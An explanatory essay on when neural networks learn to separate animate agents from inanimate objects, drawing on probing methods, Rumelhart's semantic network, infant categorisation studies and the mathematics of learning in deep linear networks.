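# When during training neural networks separate agents from objects

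## What it means for a network to separate agents from objects

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The weights start out random, and training changes them little by little as the network processes examples. A language model, a network that predicts how a text continues, therefore starts with no distinction between things that act, such as people and animals, and things that somebody acts on or with, such as stones and hammers. The untrained model already has a vector (a list of numbers) for each word, but its vector for "woman" is no nearer to the one for "dog" than to the ones for "hammer" or "stone", except by chance. After training, the model assigns a much higher probability to "The woman decided to leave" than to "The stone decided to leave".

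The distinction forms somewhere between those two states. It is an open question when this happens, whether it happens before the network draws finer distinctions, such as woman from dog or hammer from stone, and whether it happens in a short, identifiable period or gradually throughout training. Two ambiguities complicate the answer. "Agents and objects" covers two contrasts that usually, but not always, coincide, and a network can "separate" two kinds of thing in more than one sense.

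### Animate, agent, object and tool

An animate thing is a living, sentient being, meaning a person or an animal. Everything else is inanimate. *When Language Models Fall in Love* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2023) uses a similar definition, in which an animate entity is alive and sentient. Animacy is a property of kinds of thing, so a dog is animate whatever it is doing.

An agent is the participant that brings about an event, usually on purpose. Linguists call this a thematic role, and who fills it depends on the event. The dog is the agent in "The dog chased the ball" but the patient, the one acted on, in "The vet examined the dog." An object here is an inanimate physical thing, such as a stone, not the grammatical object of a verb. A tool is an object that somebody made or uses to act on something else. *Thematic roles* (Rissman and Majid, 2019) describes a tool as a physical thing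 that an agent wields to get a result, which includes both a hammer and a stone used to crack nuts.

Animate things and agents overlap heavily. In *Effects of Animacy in Grammar and Cognition*, Vihman and Nelson (2019) explain that inanimate things seldom move by themselves or change their surroundings, so living creatures start most of the events people talk about and appear as the subjects of sentences. A network that learns from text therefore nearly always encounters animacy and agency together. If a researcher tests it only on women who throw and stones that fly, a good result doesn't show which of the two it has learned to detect. Distinguishing them requires harder cases, in which an animate thing is not the agent or the agent is not animate.

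Whether something counts as an agent depends on the definition. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) uses test sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a word like "storm". Both words fill the same slot and name something that brings an event about, but a storm is neither alive nor sentient. *Semantic Representation of Context for Description of Named Rivers* defines an agent broadly, as any entity or process that causes an action, intentionally or not. The linguist David Dowty instead treated agency as a matter of degree. *Agents and Patients in Physical Settings* (Bender and Beller, 2017) lists his five marks of a typical agent: it takes part by its own will, it is sentient or perceives, it causes an event or a change in another participant,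 it moves relative to another participant, and it exists independently of the event. An engineer can have all five, but a storm has at most the last three, so it is safer to call a storm a "cause".

A sleeping dog is animate but is not an agent, if "agent" means the role of performing the action in a sentence. Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, instead use "agent" for a kind of being with an internal source of energy, goals and mental states, and they distinguish agents from things that are merely animate. In that usage, a dog remains an agent while it sleeps. The role sense is more useful for studying networks because it separates what a thing is from what it does in a given sentence. Agency may still come in degrees. *Agency effects on the binding of event elements in episodic memory* raises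 the possibility that people see an animal in action as more agentic than a passive one.

Plants are alive but, on the usual view, not sentient, so they are inanimate under the definition above. Punzo and colleagues instead define animacy as being alive, sentient *or* capable of intentional action, which makes plants animate. Ordinary speakers have no settled view either. *Why are human animacy judgments continuous rather than categorical?* (Westbury, 2023) analyses ratings in which students gave "cabbage" an average of 59 and "tomato" 38.9, on a scale that ran up to 100 for fully animate. The same students put babies and giraffes at about 50, so some of the scatter probably comes from the word "animate" itself.

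Robots and companies are inanimate on the strict definition, but both can be agents, as when a robot welds a door or a company sues its supplier. Many languages treat them as something between animate and inanimate. In *Animacy Encoding in English*, Zaenen, Carletta and colleagues devised a labelling scheme for English conversation that puts organisations, intelligent machines and vehicles under "other animates", along with animals. A group of people counts as an organisation if it has a collective voice or purpose, which a mob lacks. Vogels, Krahmer and Maes (2013) argue in *When a Stone Tries to Climb up a Slope* that such cases show animacy in language depends on how people think of a thing, and not on biology alone.

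Pictures pose a different problem. A network that sorts images by visible features and one that sorts them by what the thing is would agree on nearly every photograph of a cow or a cup. They would disagree on a cup in the shape of a cow, which has a face and legs but is an object and is used as one. Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, call such things zoomorphic objects, and their examples are a cuddly toy and a rattle that looks like a butterfly.

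Hanna and colleagues distinguish the animacy of a type from the animacy of a single instance. Peanuts are inanimate as a type, but a peanut that is in love in a story is animate. A model that has only learned which verbs usually go with each noun would get ordinary peanuts right and this one wrong.

Linguists arrange these cases on an animacy hierarchy, which in its shortest form runs from human to animal to inanimate. A noun's position on it can affect grammar. Zaenen and colleagues give an example from Navajo, where the verb has one form when a girl burns a potato and another when a potato burns a girl. Longer versions exist, and Punzo and colleagues cite one with five levels (humans, imaginary beings, animals, plants and bacteria, inanimate things). Languages differ in how they treat the middle of the hierarchy. Vogels and colleagues note that Persian gives "tree" the animate plural ending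 and "flower" the inanimate one, and Vihman and Nelson report that the Australian language Dyirbal puts storms in the same noun class as men. Languages are much more consistent about the two ends, so experimenters often prefer to test those. Punzo and colleagues include only words for persons in their animate list, and Hanna and colleagues also focus on humans and inanimate objects. The contrast is clear, but passing such a test shows only that a model distinguishes people from things, not where it places animals such as dogs.

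### What happens in training, and what researchers can look at

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a vector at each position, then updates it over several layers using information from earlier tokens. These internal vectors are called hidden states. The hidden state at "dog" can therefore differ between "The dog chased" and "The vet examined the dog". This matters for agency because a fixed vector for the word could record that dogs are animate, but not what role a dog plays in a particular sentence. A last set of weights, the readout, turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

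Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next. The loss measures the error and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the next token after "The bridge was inspected by the" is "engineer". An untrained model that assigns equal probability to 50,000 tokens gives "engineer" a probability of 1 in 50,000, and the loss is about 10.8. If a later version of the model gives it a probability of 1 in 10, the loss is 2.3.

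The gradient tells, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets how far each update moves the weights. A training step is one such update, computed on a batch of text. No labels mark women as animate and stones as inanimate. If the model learns to treat the two kinds of noun differently, it does so because the distinction helps it predict words like "decided", "said" and "who", which follow animate nouns far more often than inanimate ones. A typical image network learns by the same rule, but it receives pictures, and its loss measures the error in naming what they show.

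A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights that the developers save at a given step. Checkpoints make it possible to date changes in a network, since a researcher can load one and examine the network as it was at that step. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) studies 19 checkpoints of two models from the Pythia family, from step 1 to step 143,000. The checkpoints are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so they cover the early steps much more closely than the late ones. Researchers can't see what happens between two neighbouring checkpoints, so any date is uncertain by at least the gap between them.

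To find out what the hidden states hold, researchers most often use a probe. This is a separate, simple classifier, which they train on hidden states from one checkpoint while the network itself stays frozen. A linear probe for animacy computes

score = w · (h − m) + b

where h is the hidden state, m is the average hidden state, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples. A positive score means animate, a negative one inanimate. Geometrically the probe looks for a flat boundary with the women and dogs on one side and the hammers and stones on the other.

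Even in a random network every word has its own vector, so a probe with enough dimensions can score well by memorising each word's label. Wang and colleagues control for this by giving every word type a random label, training a second probe on those labels, and subtracting its score from the real probe's. If an animacy probe were right 95 per cent of the time and the random-label probe 70 per cent, only the 25-point difference would be evidence that the network represents animacy. Another safeguard is to test the probe on words that were not in its training data.

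### Three senses of "separated"

In the simplest sense, a network separates animate from inanimate things when their vectors form distinct groups. The vectors for woman and dog, for example, lie close together, as do those for hammer and stone, with a wide gap between the two pairs. One can check this by measuring distances, without a classifier. *DirectProbe* (2021) argues for this approach on the grounds that the score of a trained classifier, or probe, also depends on incidental training choices.

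In a second, weaker sense, a network separates agents from objects if a probe can read the distinction off its hidden states. For example, hidden states with two coordinates might place woman at (10, 1), dog at (2, 1), hammer at (10, −1) and stone at (2, −1). Woman is 2 units from hammer and 8 from dog, so grouping by distance puts woman with hammer and dog with stone. But the second coordinate is positive for the animate words and negative for the inanimate ones, so a linear probe would easily separate them without error. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so a distinction can be easy for a probe to read while contributing almost nothing to the distances.

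An untrained language model already carries information that distinguishes agents from objects, so the presence of that information can't be used to date when the network begins to separate them. The model's vector for "woman" identifies the word, and a long enough lookup table could recover from it the fact that women are animate. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a state that carries information from one that carries it in a usable format. It gives the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process them further before a simple decoder could extract it. Training a language model changes the format of the information and what the rest of the network does with it.

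That last point gives the third sense, in which the model's output depends on the distinction. Punzo and colleagues measure this directly. After each unfinished sentence, they take the model's average score for several hundred nouns that name persons and subtract its average score for several hundred inanimate nouns. For example, a model succeeds on one pair of sentences if the difference is positive after "The victim was examined by the" and negative after "The victim was blinded by the".

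A successful probe does not guarantee that a network uses the distinction between agents and objects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, notes that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Correct output does not guarantee that the network has a general distinction, either. Hanna and colleagues warn that a model might merely associate "shoe" with the verbs that go with shoes, and learn each noun separately. A stricter test is to intervene on the hidden states. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts the criterion that a network uses a piece of information if removing it from the hidden states lowers the network's performance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image networks that count objects, some internal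 vectors affect the answer although a probe can barely read the count from them, while others yield the count easily but have no effect on the answer.

The three can therefore happen at different points in training. Distinct groups cannot form before a probe can read the distinction, because a wide gap between the groups leaves room for the probe's flat boundary. But the definitions don't settle whether the output comes to depend on the distinction before or after either of those events. A probe might sort nouns by animacy at step 1,000, while the later layers don't use the difference and the predictions catch up only at step 5,000. Or the model might get "woman" and "stone" right as separate words, because both are common, well before any probe can generalise to nouns outside its training data. The distinct groups might form last, or never. Wang and colleagues time decodability and behaviour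 separately. A claim that a network learned to tell agents from objects at a certain step is incomplete unless it specifies which of these events occurred then, and whether the test was of animacy or of agency.

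## Broad categories first in early simulations and in infants

The claim that neural networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones predates language models. It rests largely on a small network that the psychologist David Rumelhart introduced around 1990 to show how a learner could acquire facts about plants and animals. Rogers and McClelland developed it into a theory of human knowledge in *Semantic Cognition* (2004), which they condensed in *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (2008). As the network trains, its hidden states first separate animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one bird or one tree from another. Psychologists call this order progressive differentiation and have long reported something like it in children.

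### Rumelhart's network

The network takes two inputs, an item and a relation. The eight items are pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon. Each has its own input unit, so nothing in the input marks a robin as more like a canary than like an oak. The four relations are "isa", "is", "can" and "has". Given "canary" and "can", the network should switch on the output units for "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing" and leave about thirty others off.

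Activity runs in one direction through the network. The item unit feeds a layer of eight representation units, whose pattern of activity is the item's hidden state. That pattern and the relation together feed a second hidden layer, which drives the outputs. Because the representation units' activity depends only on the item, the network can learn what kind of thing a canary is but cannot represent agency as a role in an event.

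The training facts come from a hierarchy that the early artificial intelligence researcher Ross Quillian proposed in the 1960s. All the items grow. Animals also move and have skin, while plants have roots. Birds have wings and feathers and can fly, fish have gills and scales and can swim, and a canary is yellow and sings. The network receives these facts as 32 pairs of an item and a relation, and one pass through all the pairs is an epoch. After each pair, gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly, using an error signal passed back from the outputs.

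The weights started out small and random, so the eight hidden states were almost identical at first. After 250 epochs they still differed little. Plants and animals separated first. By epoch 750 birds had also separated from fish and trees from flowers, and by epoch 2,500 each item had a clearly distinct pattern. The distances between groups changed continuously, but they grew quickly for a while and then levelled off before the next split.

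This first split divides animate from inanimate things only because plants count as inanimate. The training set contains no stones, hammers or other lifeless objects, so the simulation doesn't show when a network would separate a person from a tool.

Categories can emerge in a different order in a network's hidden states than in its outputs. In a larger version with 21 items, Rogers and McClelland trained the network more often on everyday names such as "bird" and "tree" than on "animal" or "canary", because parents use everyday names more often when they talk to children. The hidden states again separated animals from plants first, but the network produced "bird" and "tree" correctly before it produced either "animal" and "plant" or "canary" and "oak". For a time it also called goats and canaries "dog", because dogs came up eight times as often as any other land animal, but it never called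 pines "dog".

### Coherent covariation

Rogers and McClelland attribute the order to coherent covariation, the tendency of a set of properties to occur together across many items. Four of the eight items move, have skin and are animals, and the other four have none of these properties.

Early in training, the network's hidden state is nearly the same for all four animals, so any change to the output weights changes their scores by nearly the same amount. Suppose the network gives every animal a score of 0.5 for "move" and 0.5 for "fly". The correct score for "move" is 1 for all four, so each error is +0.5 and the corrections add up. For "fly", the errors are +0.5 for the robin and the canary and −0.5 for the salmon and the sunfish, so the corrections cancel out. The network can't learn which animals fly until birds and fish have different hidden states.

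Birds and fish have similar hidden states at first. To change an item's hidden state, the error on "fly" has to pass back through the output weights, and it passes only weakly through weights that don't yet carry useful information about flying. Animals and plants separate sooner because many properties distinguish them and every item belongs to one group or the other. Once the two groups differ slightly, the output weights begin to use the difference. That strengthens the error signal that comes back, which pushes the groups further apart. The same cycle later separates birds from fish, and it makes each split fast once it has started.

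Frequency alone matters much less than coherent covariation. Three of the items are yellow (the canary, the daisy and the sunfish) and only two have wings, yet the network learns that the canary has wings well before it learns the bird's color. Wings come with feathers, flight and the name "bird", whereas the yellow items have little else in common. The network is quickest to learn properties that all eight items share, such as growing, but these don't distinguish one item from another. Coherent covariation also causes mistakes. Midway through training, the network attributes leaves to the pine because leaves go with other plant properties, and it corrects this only later.

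This account does not favour broad categories as such. Rogers and McClelland point out that training would do little to make a network separate toys from tools, though both are broad, because neither category has a large set of properties that its members share and other things lack. By the same reasoning, people and hammers should separate early, since they differ in many properties that occur together, while tools might separate from other lifeless objects quite late.

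The order changes with different training data. In one simulation, the network encountered facts about appearance more often than other facts. At epoch 500, colour strongly affected how its hidden states grouped the items, and the yellow sunfish, daisy and canary tended to be grouped together. By epoch 2,500, the network had regrouped the items into plants and animals. The prediction that animacy comes first therefore depends on the statistics of the training data. *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives the order mathematically from those statistics for a simplified network whose units only add and multiply.

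### The evidence from infants

Saxe and colleagues cite two works for the claim that children acquire broad distinctions first, a 1979 book by the psychologist Frank Keil and a set of experiments with infants. *Concept formation in infancy* (Mandler and McDonough, 1993) reports the experiments, which tested whether infants of 7 to 11 months sort things into categories. The method, called object examination, relies on infants losing interest in toys of a familiar kind. If infants have handled several animals and then examine a vehicle for longer than another animal, they have presumably noticed that the vehicle is a different kind of thing.

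The infants distinguished animals from vehicles at 9 and 11 months, and more weakly at 7 months. Shape can't easily explain this, because they distinguished birds from aeroplanes even though both had outstretched wings and the same texture. They did not distinguish dogs from fish or rabbits, though the same infants did distinguish cars from motorcycles and aeroplanes. Broad categories therefore came before finer ones for animals but not for vehicles.

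Rogers and McClelland simulated this kind of experiment with a version of their network that received visible features as input, such as colours, wings, legs and petals. They chose the features so that none was common to all animals or to all plants, and they left category names out of training. At different points in training, they presented four similar birds, a fifth bird that shared only its wings with them, and a flower or fish that looked more like the four birds than the fifth bird did. At first the network grouped the items by appearance. With more training it grouped the fifth bird with the others and separated the flower, and later it also separated the fish. The network had learned to give extra weight to wings because they occurred with many other properties in the training data. Infants might learn to distinguish birds from aeroplanes in the same way, although the simulation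 contained no vehicles.

*Infants rapid learning about self propelled objects* (2017), however, cites several studies using photographs in which infants of 3 to 4 months formed both narrow categories, such as cats and dogs, and broad ones, such as animals and furniture. If these studies measure the same ability as the toy experiments, narrow categories do not develop late. Mandler argues that they measure different abilities, that a 3-month-old can see that cats look different from dogs without having separate concepts of them, and that the first concepts are broad and abstract. In *Advancing Downward to the Basic Level*, Mandler and McDonough tried to test concepts more directly by acting out an event, such as washing dishes in a toy sink, and then letting children imitate it with either another sink or a bathtub. Children of 14 months did not reliably distinguish household objects at this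 level of detail.

Some findings still conflict even if the distinction between seeing and understanding is right. *Biological Motion Primes the Animate/Inanimate Distinction in Infancy* reviews experiments that record the order in which children touch a mixed set of toys. In these, 18-month-olds separated animals from vehicles but not cars from motorcycles. Infants half their age had distinguished cars from motorcycles when they handled the toys one at a time. Ages from different kinds of test therefore can't be compared, and only the order in which distinctions appear within a single test is informative.

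Spriet, Abassi and colleagues (2022), in *Visual object categorization in infancy*, used the same test for many categories. They showed pairs of pictures to 24 infants of 4 months, 24 of 10 months and 25 of 19 months. The 72 pictures showed human and animal faces and bodies, and large and small objects, both natural and artificial. An eye tracker recorded how long each infant looked at each picture, and the researchers used the difference in looking time to measure how different the two things seemed to the infant. If infants group things by animacy, this difference should be larger for a parrot and a car than for a parrot and a camel.

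At 4 months, visually striking features guided where infants looked. By 10 months, their looking times reflected the distinction between animate and inanimate things. By 19 months, looking times also reflected the distinction between humans and other animals, and four of the eight narrow categories had emerged: human bodies, animal bodies, animal faces and small natural objects. The 19-month-olds showed no sign of separating natural objects from artificial ones, which suggests that a category of artificial objects, and narrower ones such as tools, develop later than the distinction between animate and inanimate things.

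Two details make the dates less certain. When Spriet and colleagues tested 4-month-olds with pictures in which every object covered the same number of pixels, the infants also grouped things by animacy, so large pictures may have hidden an ability that already existed. The 19-month-olds also preferred looking at animate things, for 2.1 seconds on average against 1.6 for inanimate ones. This general preference would by itself produce large differences for pairs of one animate and one inanimate thing. It requires infants to tell the two apart in some way, but not necessarily to have a concept of living things.

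Brain scans suggest a much earlier age. In 2024 Yan and colleagues wrote that nobody knew when category representations emerge in infants' brains. Two years later O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues published a study in *Nature Neuroscience* based on scans of awake infants at 2 months and again at 9. According to Nature Asia (2026), brain activity at 2 months already distinguished object categories much as it does in adults, including animate from inanimate things and large from small ones. These distinctions appeared in the ventrotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps to recognise objects. The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* reports that a neighbouring region that supports the perception of shape, the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, did not distinguish categories at that age.

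These scans are compatible with the looking-time results. Like a successful probe of a network's hidden states, they show that the activity contains the distinction, but not that the infant's behaviour depends on it yet. But they weaken the case for a fixed order, because the distinction between large and small objects was present at the same age as the distinction between animate and inanimate things.

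### Is the category of agents built in?

Infants may also distinguish agents from objects early because some of the knowledge behind the distinction is innate, as the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey have argued. On this view, the most important properties of agents, such as having goals, can't be seen directly. Infants would be born with a tendency to attribute these properties to anything with certain visible signs, such as legs or motion that starts without a push. Experience would then teach them what particular agents look like.

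A serious argument for this is that the world contains far more correlations than a learner could usefully track, and many are irrelevant. Nearly all washing machines and polar bears are white, but whiteness seems to matter only to what a polar bear is. A learner without guidance might waste its time on the wrong correlations.

Evidence from very young infants and other species also supports the hypothesis that evolution shaped the visual cortex's organisation by category and that this organisation is present early, perhaps at birth. Spriet and colleagues cite studies in which infants soon after birth preferred faces to upside-down faces and the motion of living things to other motion. They add that the visual cortex of monkeys is organised in a similar way, and that in humans this organisation varies little with visual experience. The results at 2 months also fit the hypothesis, since infants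 of that age have blurred vision and have seen little of the world.

Infants also connect animals with a particular kind of motion from an early age. In *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants*, 35 infants saw a pair of toys, such as a dog and a truck, before a half-transparent screen covered them. A shadow then moved behind the screen in a way typical of either an animal or a vehicle. When an object then appeared, the infants looked at it longer if it didn't match the motion, and the effect was large. But the infants had had 7 months to watch people, pets and cars, so they could have learned the link.

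Rakison and Lupyan (2008), in *Developing Object Concepts in Infancy*, argue that an ordinary associative learner could pick up the regularities that separate agents from objects, because these are visible, if only now and then. People and animals usually start moving by themselves, take winding paths and cause things to happen. Tools, plants and furniture usually move only when something pushes them, travel in straight lines and are acted on by other things. Rakison and Lupyan ran six simulations with one general-purpose network design. The network learned to connect how things look, including their moving parts, with the path of their motion, how the motion starts and their causal role.

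The simulation of causal role comes closer to agency than anything in Rumelhart's network, because it concerns the role a thing plays in an event. But it concerns the usual link between a thing's appearance and that role, so it doesn't separate animacy from agency.

Experiments on infants partly support the idea that visible parts come first. David Rakison and colleagues gave 12-month-olds toy trucks with legs and toy cows with wheels, and the infants treated the trucks as animals and the cows as vehicles. But Sabina Pauen found that 11-month-olds could tell toy animals from toy furniture even when both had similar legs and the furniture had knobs identical to the animals' eyes. At least by that age, no single obvious part accounts for the distinction.

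Coherent covariation counters the argument about irrelevant correlations. A network doesn't need to be told in advance which correlations matter, because a large set of properties that occur together strongly affects its hidden states, while an isolated pair has little effect. The reply to the evidence from newborns is weaker. Spriet and colleagues note that a preference for faces shows only that infants can tell two things apart, not that they have a category with members. But such a preference could direct attention to the experiences from which a learner would acquire the category.

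The two sides are closer than they appear. Rakison and Lupyan assume that infants are born with some biases in attention, and they call their simulations a "sufficiency account", meaning that associative learning could produce the concepts, not that infants learn them this way. Rumelhart's network has a single output unit for "move", which treats a salmon's swimming and a robin's flight as the same thing. A defender of innate knowledge can reply that noticing this similarity is the hard part, and that the programmers built it in. Rogers and McClelland accept that perception may come with filters that pick out such similarities, but they doubt that infants have separate filters for animals and for objects before they have learned anything about either.

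The order in which distinctions appear can't settle the dispute. Both a built-in system and learning from properties that strongly go together would make animacy appear early. A distinction that appears late isn't necessarily learned, either. Rhodri Cusack, one of the neuroscientists behind the scans at 2 months, suggests in The Transmitter that the lateral region may develop slowly because it needs connections to the motor system, which form as babies learn to reach and grasp. An artificial network's random starting weights contain no rule about animals, so if the network separates animals from objects first, the cause must lie in the training data, the way the programmers encoded the data, the network's design or the learning procedure. Researchers can change each of these and see whether the order changes, which they can't do with an infant's whole experience of the world.

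### An experiment with adults

Experimenters can control the data adults learn from by teaching them about invented things. In *Learning Dynamics of Semantic Knowledge in Humans and Neural Networks* (Rubruck, Saxe and Summerfield, 2023), 49 adults learned the properties of four pictured planets over eight blocks of trials. On each trial, a participant chose three properties for a planet and then saw the correct answer. The seven properties formed a three-level hierarchy, with one shared by all four planets, two each shared by a pair, and four each unique to one planet.

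Participants learned the property shared by all four planets fastest, but this is weak evidence about broad distinctions, since such a property doesn't distinguish any of the planets, just as growing doesn't distinguish a canary from an oak. The better evidence is that participants were more accurate on properties shared by pairs than on those of single planets, although only the latter identify a planet uniquely. Nobody is born with knowledge of these planets, so the order can't reflect an innate category, though adults may well expect new things to come in groups and subgroups.

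Rubruck and colleagues then trained simple networks on the same task, using random starting weights with variances from 1 down to 0.00001. They compared how strongly people and networks associated each planet with each property as they learned. Networks with small starting weights matched the human participants best, whether or not their units were linear. This fits Rogers and McClelland's explanation that small starting weights give all items nearly the same hidden state at first, so what the network learns about one item carries over to the rest. Large random weights give each item a distinct hidden state from the start, so less carries over.

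The evidence that people learn the levels in separate stages is weaker than the evidence that they learn them in order. If people mastered one level before starting on the next, the gaps between levels should widen and then close over the eight blocks, but the change in the gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.067).

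## Why deep linear networks learn broad distinctions first

Rumelhart's network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish, but a simulation of eight items can't show how much that order depends on the particular facts and settings. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied a network simple enough to solve exactly. Like Rumelhart's network, it has a hidden layer and learns by gradient descent, but it is linear. The solution is a formula for how long the network takes to learn each distinction in its data.

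### The network and its average update

The network receives an item as a vector x and predicts the item's properties as a vector ŷ. In the simplest version, x has one entry per item, with a 1 for the current item and 0 everywhere else. A weight matrix W1 turns x into a hidden state h, and a second matrix W2 turns h into the prediction:

h = W1 x

ŷ = W2 h = W2 W1 x

The network is linear because each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. Because the product W2 W1 is itself a single matrix, two such layers can't compute anything that one layer couldn't, but they learn differently.

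The loss is half the squared length of the error, y − ŷ, where y lists the item's true properties. For one item, gradient descent changes the weights by

change in W1 = λ W2ᵀ (y − ŷ) xᵀ

change in W2 = λ (y − ŷ) hᵀ

where λ is the learning rate and ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. The change in each matrix depends on the other one (W1 enters the second line through h). While W2 is close to zero, W1 hardly moves, and the reverse holds too.

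If λ is small, the weights barely change within one pass through the items, so their total change depends only on averages over the data. Let C be the average of y xᵀ and X the average of x xᵀ. Then

τ dW1/dt = W2ᵀ (C − W2 W1 X)

τ dW2/dt = (C − W2 W1 X) W1ᵀ

t is time in epochs, and τ is 1 divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of items. C is the table of items and properties, divided by the number of items. X measures how strongly the inputs vary and how much they resemble one another. Saxe and colleagues assume the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, so X is the identity matrix and drops out. The bracketed term is the part of the table the network has not yet learned.

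### One equation for each mode

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any table as a sum of independent patterns, or modes:

C = s₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + s₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

In each mode, v gives every item a position on some contrast, u gives every property a weight on the same contrast, and the singular value s is the strength of the mode. Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In one mode of their example, v is positive for the two animals and negative for the two plants, and u is positive for moving and negative for having roots.

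The next step is to express W1 and W2 in terms of these modes. In the new coordinates C has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the weights start out diagonal as well, the matrix equations split into separate pairs, one for each mode. Let c be the strength with which W1 passes on a mode, and d the strength with which W2 does:

τ dc/dt = d (s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c (s − cd)

The difference between c² and d² stays constant during training, so if both start close to zero, they are nearly equal by the time they have grown. One can then follow a single number, a = cd, which measures how much of the mode the whole network has learned:

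τ da/dt = 2a (s − a)

Biologists use the same equation for a population that grows until it fills its habitat. While a is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, which at first makes no visible difference to the output. Then it rises quickly and levels off at s. The full solution is an S-shaped curve,

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting strength. The *Supplementary Information* by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli also solves for the time the mode takes to reach any given strength a₁:

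t = (τ/2s) ln [a₁ (s − a₀) / (a₀ (s − a₁))]

For a mode that starts at a small strength ε and ends within ε of its final value, this is approximately

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time depends mainly on the factor 1/s. A mode three times as strong takes a little more than a third as long to learn.

*Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) attributes the S-shape to feedback between the layers. The size of each layer's weights determines how fast the other layer's weights change, so a mode with an early lead extends it. Rogers and McClelland described a similar cycle in their simulations, and in *Position* it follows from two short equations.

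A network without a hidden layer has a single weight matrix and no such feedback. The strength b of each mode then follows

τ db/dt = s − b

In a shallow network with no hidden layer, all modes start to rise at once, and at any moment they have all covered the same fraction of the distance to their final values. A mode of strength s comes within ε of its final value in time τ ln(s/ε), without the factor 1/s that appears for the deep network. The shallow network eventually computes the same function as the deep one, but it doesn't learn broad distinctions first. Learning them first therefore requires both a hidden layer and data whose modes differ in strength.

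### Woman, dog, hammer and stone

Suppose a table lists the properties of a woman, a dog, a hammer and a stone. All four share 4 properties, such as having weight. The woman and the dog share 4 more, such as breathing, and the hammer and the stone share another 4. Each item also has 1 property of its own, such as the woman's ability to speak.

Every item then has 9 properties, of which it shares 8 with its partner and 4 with each item in the other pair. For a table this regular, the squares of the singular values follow by addition and subtraction. The mode for what all four items share has 9 + 8 + 4 + 4 = 25. For the animate/inanimate mode, the overlap with the other pair counts against the contrast, which gives 9 + 8 − 4 − 4 = 9. Each mode within a pair has 9 − 8 = 1. The singular values are therefore 5, 3 and 1, with two modes of strength 1. (Dividing the table by the number of items would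 only change the unit of time.)

The table below gives the time at which each mode reaches half its final strength, from a starting strength of 0.001.

| Mode | Singular value | With a hidden layer | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 5 | 0.85 τ | 0.69 τ |
| Animate/inanimate | 3 | 1.33 τ | 0.69 τ |
| Woman/dog and hammer/stone | 1 | 3.45 τ | 0.69 τ |

The deep network learns that everything has weight, then separates the woman and the dog from the hammer and the stone, and much later separates the members of each pair.

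The same solution gives the hidden states. Along each mode, an item's position is √a times its entry in v. At 2 τ the woman and the dog are 0.32 apart, while the woman and the hammer are 1.73 apart. By the end of training these distances grow to 1.41 and 2, so the two groups are much tighter in the middle of training than at the end. Separation measured by the tightness of the groups would therefore decline late in training, although the animate/inanimate mode never weakens.

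The formula also shows how sudden the change is. A mode takes about 2.2 τ/s to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of its strength, however small it was at the start. For the animate/inanimate mode, the climb takes 0.73 τ, from about 0.97 τ to 1.70 τ, which is over 40 per cent of the training time up to that point. From a starting strength of one ten-billionth, the midpoint comes later, at 4.02 τ, but the climb still takes 0.73 τ. As the starting weights approach zero, so does the climb's share of the training time. Whether the network learns in visible stages therefore depends on its starting weights as well as on the data.

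### The data decide which split comes first

If the hammer and the stone each have 4 properties of their own instead of 1, and the woman and the dog stay the same, then the hammer and the stone each have 12 properties and still share 8. The mode that separates them has a singular value of √(12 − 8) = 2, and they separate at 1.90 τ. The animate/inanimate mode also becomes slightly stronger and still comes first, reaching its midpoint at 1.25 τ. The woman and the dog don't separate until 3.45 τ, much later than the hammer and the stone, although both distinctions are on the same level of the hierarchy.

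The order can even reverse. If the hammer and the stone have 13 properties of their own, the hammer/stone mode is exactly as strong as the animate/inanimate mode. With 14 or more, the network separates the hammer from the stone before it separates either from the woman. As in Rogers and McClelland's account, a distinction isn't learned earlier just because it is broad.

Deep linear networks learn broad distinctions first for a large class of data. Saxe and colleagues modelled properties as if they had evolved along a family tree. Each property starts at the root as present or absent, with equal probability, and has a small probability of switching at every branch. They proved that with many such properties, the singular values always decrease from the top of the tree to the bottom, so the network learns the higher branches first. If every branch splits into the same large number of smaller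 ones, the time to learn a level grows exponentially with its distance from the root.

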